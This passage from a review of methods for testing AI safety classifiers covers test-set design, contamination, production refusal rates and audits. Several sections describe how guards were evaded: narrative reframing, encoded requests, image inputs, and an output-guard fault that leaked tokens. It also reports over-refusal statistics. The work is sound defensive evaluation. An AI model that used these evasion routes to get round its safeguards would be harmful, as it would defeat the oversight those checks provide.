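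k = √[ (A / B) × (1 − ρ) / ρ ]

If a seed costs four times as much as a variant, the best number of variants per seed is two when results on variants of the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, and six when the correlation is 0.1. Testers who want a precise overall miss rate should therefore usually add seeds, rather than more variants, once they have a few variants of each seed.

Variants are more useful for measuring the effect of a change. Comparing two versions of the same request removes the differences between requests, so a high correlation between the versions' results makes the comparison more precise. For example, 3,495 of HateCheck's draft cases were made from 460 templates, mostly by inserting the names of different groups. One classifier got 34.9% of the template cases about women right, but 69% to 74% of those about each of the other six groups. Only the group's name differed,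 so the gap cannot come from the rest of the wording.

The same design makes the scores on individual tests less certain. A typical test has 140 cases, which would be 20 templates with seven groups each. If results from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the 140 cases provide only as much information as 35 independent ones, and the margin of error on a score of 89% is about 10 points instead of 5.

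Making an evaluation set larger also does not reduce its rate of label errors. OR-Bench has so many prompts that random error hardly matters, but an estimated 1.8% of them are harmful, and that share would stay the same if the set were ten times larger.

### Freezing and splitting the set

Once the labels are final, the testers freeze the set. Xiao prepared all the variants for the DonkeyRail tests in advance and did not rewrite or drop any based on their scores. One of the six versions of each text was an unchanged copy used as a control.

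OR-Bench's developers deliberately broke this rule in the hard subset by choosing prompts that models had refused. Such a subset is useful for comparing new models, but it exaggerates the refusal rates of the models used to select it. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their own results and recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use.

Developers also need some items for choosing thresholds and fixing bugs. How they separate these from the test items determines what the final score covers.

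| Kept out of development | What the score then covers |
|---|---|
| Some seeds, with all their variants | New requests with familiar kinds of change |
| One or more kinds of change | Kinds of change that the developers did not prepare for |
| A whole source | Text from other writers, websites or generators |

Assigning variants to the development and test sets at random is a mistake, because versions of the same request would end up in both. Xiao kept six framings for development and twelve others for testing. The DonkeyRail results showed that a threshold can work on familiar templates and fail on new ones.

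WildGuardTest comes from the same generation process as much of WildGuard's training data. Rao and colleagues trained a version of WildGuard without the machine-written attack prompts. Its F1 on the attack prompts in WildGuardTest fell from 85.5 to 77.1, below GPT-4's 81.6, while its average on five public benchmarks fell only from 86.1 to 84.6. WildGuard's lead over GPT-4 on attack prompts therefore depended on training with prompts from the same generator. Leaving out the prompts from real users, only about 2% of the training data, lowered its ToxicChat score by 10.3 points. ToxicChat also consists of real users' prompts.

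### Public or private items?

Outsiders can check a public set. Researchers were able to relabel borderline prompts from WildGuardMix, as described earlier, only because they had access to them. Public results can also lead to quick changes. After Röttger and colleagues released early XSTest results, Meta removed the default instructions that had made Llama 2 refuse so many safe prompts. But developers can train on public items, deliberately or by accident, as happened with PL-Guard. Even if they don't, a public set may become too easy. Cui and colleagues reported that by 2024, Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts.

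Private items avoid most of this, but readers then have to trust the labels. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests AI models, not stand-alone classifiers, publishes its results and method but withholds its benchmark items to keep them out of training data. Even private items must be sent to the company that runs a commercial guard when the guard is tested over the internet.

A tester can divide the seeds at random into a public half and a private half. If a classifier does much better on the public half, its training data probably included that half. Outside reviewers can check a sample of the private half by labeling it under a confidentiality agreement. The tester can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the private file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the items.

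Adding new items keeps an evaluation set useful as language and classifiers change. OR-Bench's automated process produces them with little effort, but an updated set may be easier or harder than the old one. Testers should therefore run at least one unchanged classifier on both versions before comparing scores across years.

### A plan for a small evaluation set

Suppose the gardening website wants to know whether its input guard misses cheating questions when users put them in a story. A small team could plan the set like this:

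| Step | Decision |
|---|---|
| Policy | Flag requests for usable advice on cheating in contests. Allow growing advice, and stories or news that leave out the method. |
| Seeds | Write 120 harmful requests, and turn each into a harmless one with the smallest possible edit. Base half of the pairs on real messages. |
| Changes | Make four variants of all 240 requests: misspelled, reworded by hand, unchanged inside a request for a story, and unchanged after a neutral paragraph as long as the story text. |
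| Review | Have three people label all 1,200 items without seeing the intended label or any verdict. Rewrite failures and label them again. |
| Split | Use 20 pairs to test the software, 50 for a public half and 50 for a private half. Keep all variants of a pair together. |
| Freeze | Fix the items, the threshold and the main comparison before running the guard. |
| Run | Run the originals twice to find the noise floor, and every variant once. |

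The gardening review takes 3,600 judgements. Rao and colleagues paid annotators a total of $4,305, including qualification rounds and bonuses, for about 6,700 judgements, or roughly 65 cents each. At that price, the review would cost about $2,300, plus relabelling for any rewritten items.

The main comparison is between the story and the neutral paragraph on the 100 harmful requests in the test halves. Suppose the guard misses 15 requests in the story and 3 after the neutral paragraph, with 2 missed in both. Then 13 are missed only in the story and 1 only after the neutral paragraph, and the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.002. If it misses 15 and 9, with 5 in common, the split is 10 to 4 and the p-value is 0.18. The set can therefore detect a difference of about 12 points but not reliably one of 6. Detecting smaller effects would require more pairs.

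The team should also count how many harmless requests the guard flags inside the story. If results for versions of the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, 100 harmful seeds with five versions each estimate the overall miss rate about as precisely as 167 independent requests would. At a miss rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 4.6 points. The miss rates on the public and private halves would have to differ by about 9 points before the team could suspect contamination.

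A hundred harmless seeds are far too few to measure false alarms on ordinary traffic. The team can run the guard on 10,000 ordinary messages and have people label only the ones it flags. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the labelers will find about ten false alarms, which is enough to rule out a rate of 1% but not 0.15%.

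## What do tests of deployed safeguards add?

Most of the studies so far ran guard models by themselves on items that researchers chose. Such studies can't show how many ordinary users a guard would interrupt, because that depends on the requests users send. They also can't show how much protection a guard adds to a chatbot that already refuses many harmful requests. Developers can measure both on their own services, and outsiders can test commercial services as users.

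### Anthropic's classifiers on real traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system, which combined an input guard with an output guard. The guards learned from synthetic examples based on a written list of permitted and restricted topics, called the constitution. An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For a later version, the researchers narrowed the policy to chemical weapons, expanded the list of permitted topics and reset the thresholds. Adding this version raised the refusal rate on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, with a margin of error of roughly 0.17 points.

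The breadth of the policy made a large difference. When the constitution also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai. Some users also face far more false alarms than the average. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A professional chemist's questions are probably more like those in GPQA.

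For the successor system, Cunningham and colleagues used a shadow deployment, in which a classifier judges real traffic but its verdicts don't affect users. The final system ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Its first stage, a probe, passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second. The paper lists production refusal rates for four designs:

| System | Share of production queries refused |
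|---|---|
| Older design, with separate input and output guards | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% |
| Two such classifiers in a chain | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe as the first stage | 0.050% |

The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the new design accounts for little of that drop, because the paper's own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries. The 0.05% is also a share of conversations, while the 0.38% is a share of queries, and the thresholds differed. Two of the other designs refused fewer queries than the final system, but the final system needed much less compute and resisted human testers best.

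The thresholds for the first two designs were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but the designs refused a smaller share of production traffic, so testing on the public dataset overestimated the refusal rate in this case. Several of the thresholds described earlier erred in the other direction.

### What a flag rate leaves out

A production flag rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

flag rate = harmful share × recall + harmless share × false-alarm rate

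A flag rate of 0.05% therefore means that the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.05%, but it doesn't show how many harmful queries the classifier missed. Suppose a million queries include 600 harmful ones, and the classifier flags 500 queries in total. The flag rate is 0.05% whether the classifier caught 500 of the harmful queries or missed all 600 and flagged 500 harmless ones.

Developers can find out how many flags are right by having people label them, which means reading 500 queries per million. Finding misses takes far more reading. If one query in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier misses a tenth of those, people would have to read about 100,000 passed queries to find one miss. Developers can reduce this work by sampling more heavily from queries that scored just below the threshold. That helps less with harmful queries that scored very low, and a change of wording or framing may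 produce such misses.

Anthropic paid people to attack the system so it could estimate how often the classifiers missed, and these tests also exposed a fault outside the classifiers. One participant in the 2025 program seemed to have found a general way past the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues then discovered that the surrounding software had been sending users up to 128 more tokens after the output guard flagged an answer. A benchmark of the guard alone would not have revealed this fault, because it would have counted those answers as caught.

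### Longer and multi-turn conversations at Google DeepMind

Most benchmark items are single short prompts, while real users hold conversations and paste in long files. Kramár and colleagues built tests for both when they developed cyberattack probes for Gemini. For ordinary traffic, they trained on prompts from one Google product and tested on coding prompts from another, after removing personal information. The long harmless prompts are mostly code and average more than 900,000 tokens.

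The multi-turn tests are close to contrast pairs. In the attacks, a synthetic conversation starts out harmless or ambiguous and becomes openly malicious after several turns. The harmless conversations also discuss cybersecurity over several turns but never become malicious.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
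|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 13.7% | 63.3% | 8.2% | 0.5% |
| Redesigned probe | 8.6% | 26.3% | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest token scores | 9.5% | 20.9% | 9.8% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 13.5% | 19.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt | 16.0% | 20.9% | 13.1% | 0.2% |

The redesigned probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well on short attacks, but the probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks. Flash flagged more of the harmless conversations, though this difference is uncertain because the published percentages are consistent with a set of only 61 conversations. With a set of that size, the 11.5% of harmless conversations flagged by the probe has a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 22%.

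The third probe shows why long harmless prompts belong in the test. It caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts, a failure that testing only attacks would not have revealed. The probe depends on the highest-scoring tokens anywhere in the prompt, and among a million tokens, a few are likely to score high by chance.

Kramár and colleagues also tested framing by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each short attack as a narrative containing the request. An automated check confirmed that the resulting answers were still harmful. The redesigned probe's miss rate rose from 8.6% to 42.5%, and Flash's rose from 8.6% to 20.7%. The test included no harmless requests in the same narrative form, so the effect on false alarms is unknown. The researchers say their findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini. The miss rates come from test sets and don't measure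 how often the live probes interrupt users.

### Launch documents and system cards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with broad safeguards on the general-access model for subjects such as cybersecurity. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This rate can't be compared directly with the earlier system's 0.05% of queries, partly because the new safeguards covered more subjects and partly because a session contains many queries. If each query independently had a 1% chance of triggering the safeguards, 4.9% of five-query sessions would trigger them at least once. A 0.1% chance per query would give the same rate for 50-query sessions.

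In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Because the 85% covers all blocks, it doesn't show how many of the removed blocks were mistakes and how many were correct.

The number of false positives reported also depends on how the term is defined. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 defines them as blocked uses that the classifier was not intended to block. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity, so it expects the classifiers to block some benign or borderline uses. A harmless request that falls inside the margin is therefore not a false positive by this definition, although the user still gets no help. The card reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than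 Fable 5 had at launch, but that its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

The same card reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The result describes the model's own behaviour, and Fable users may see additional refusals from the classifiers.

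OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on challenging requests from production traffic and red-teaming. OpenAI reports that the model handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused harmless ones less often. Difficult requests make it easier to detect a difference between two models, but they don't measure how often ordinary users encounter errors. The test also measured the quality of the responses, so how much a classifier contributed to them is unknown. In a later change to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A classifier that passes its tests could likewise be unreliable in other settings.

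In its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI also gives benchmark scores for its internal safety reasoner, a classifier with an F1 of 81.3% on ToxicChat and 82.8% on OpenAI's own moderation set. The open 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 79.9% and 82.9%. These scores are close enough to suggest that studies of the open model are a fair guide to the internal model's accuracy on similar text, though not to its consistency.

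### Audits from outside

Commercial moderation services are easier to audit than chatbots because they return the classifier's verdict or score directly. An outsider can send two versions of a text and compare the results, as Wang and colleagues did with services from Google and Huawei.

*Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries based on four hate speech datasets. The services often relied on words for groups of people, such as "black", to predict hate speech, which is the kind of shortcut Wu and Wei warned about. All five also missed too much implicit hate, which belittles a group without using slurs or the group's name, especially hate against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. So many queries make random error small for these datasets, but they don't correct label errors,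 and the mix of texts may differ from what customers send.

*RefusalBench* tests complete chat services with biology research prompts that range from benign to dual-use. In May 2026, the refusal rates of 19 models on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The benchmark also includes 15 prompts that every model should refuse, and three models failed this check. Nine models reliably refused the clearly dangerous prompts, but on the leaderboard they refused between 3% (Grok 4.20) and 91% (Kimi K2.6) of the benign ones. A test of dangerous prompts alone would not have shown this difference. Fifteen prompts are also too few to establish a low miss rate, because a model that refused all of them could still miss up to about 18% of similar prompts.

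Outsiders can also test situations that developers may not have considered. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad and Nissani, 2026) describes an evaluation of chatbots with 120 pairs of scenarios about refugees and asylum. Native speakers scored the answers in English, Farsi, Arabic, Kurdish and Pashto. The team then turned recurring failures into written policies for guard models, and found that guards gave different scores under the same policy in English and in Farsi. Some criteria, such as whether a recommended charity exists, couldn't be judged from the text. When 35 conference participants compared judges with and without tools such as web search, 90% of the verdicts agreed. The participants chose their own scenarios, so this figure may not hold for typical use.

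Developers and outsiders have access to different information:

| | Developer | Outside tester |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | Can measure flag rates and label samples | Has to guess the mix of requests |
| Choice of tests | May leave out weak areas, knowingly or not | Can test any language, subject or group |
| Scores and thresholds | Can see how close each item was | Often sees only the final answer |
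| Changes to the system | Knows which version ran | May test a service that changes during the study |
| Publication | Can withhold poor results | Can publish results that the developer dislikes |
| Source of a refusal | Can log it | Usually has to infer it |

### Who refused, the classifier or the model?

A refusal from a chatbot with a guard may come from the guard or from the model's own training. The *RefusalBench* paper attributes the high refusal rate of Anthropic's models to the service through which users reach them, partly because 99.8% of the refusals had the same reason code, for safety policy. A separate filter would produce such uniformity, but a model that had learned one standard reason for refusing might too, so the evidence is only suggestive.

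Someone who runs the guard can separate the two exactly. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, used guards that replace a blocked answer with a fixed sentence. They counted a refusal as the guard's if it matched this sentence exactly, and had a language model identify refusals among the remaining answers. A blocked request never reaches the main model, so no refusal counts twice. The guard's share is then

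guard's share = guard's blocks / (guard's blocks + model's refusals)

The table shows results for WildGuard in front of two open models, with 100 harmful requests in each test. For the second and third rows, software had rewritten the requests in an encoded form.

| Text the guard received | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
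| The encoded request, as a user would send it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the encoding | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Only the cases in the first two rows can occur in a real service. In the third, the evaluator gave the guard a text no user had sent. This mistake is easy to make because test software often stores the plain and encoded versions side by side. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of four other evaluation programs and a widely used benchmark. They found conditions that would allow the mistake, but no other published results inflated by it.

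Total refusals can hide a guard that does nothing. When harmful requests were presented in images, one model refused 100 of 100 with a guard that reads images and 91 of 100 with a text-only guard. The image-reading guard produced 99 of the 100 refusals, while the text-only guard produced none of the 91. The text-only guards also passed every harmless image request, so their verdict on image requests never varied.

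The guard's share of refusals still overstates what the guard adds, because the guard acts first and its share includes requests that the model would have refused anyway. In an invented example with 100 harmful requests, the model alone would refuse 70 and the guard blocks 60, including 50 of those 70. Together they refuse 80. The guard's share is 60 out of 80, or 75%, but adding the guard prevents only 10 harmful answers.

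To measure what a guard adds, a tester has to run the same requests with and without it. When Zhang and colleagues did this with encoded requests, WildGuard lowered the share that got a harmful answer by 9 to 20 percentage points. When they used the plain text of those requests instead, the apparent benefit was 38 to 59 points. Sharma and colleagues made the same kind of comparison at Anthropic, using kinds of jailbreak that they had kept out of training. The model alone blocked 14% of attempts, and the guarded system blocked more than 95%. Most of that protection therefore came from the classifiers, at least on these attempts, which the researchers had selected because they worked on a model without safety training.

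Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces a safety index that scores models on harmful requests and harmless ones of the same type. Artificial Analysis tested proprietary models through the developers' own services, so those results include any classifiers running there. It ran open-weight models locally without classifiers. Two models may therefore have the same score even though classifiers contributed to only one of them. The index also doesn't show how an open model would perform behind a company's own guard. The article separates refusals by the service from refusals by the model. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement, so it provides no evidence on disputed items.

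Some classifier flags don't lead to a refusal. At launch, when Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. An outsider who counted only refusals would wrongly record a flagged request as passed whenever Opus 4.8 complied.
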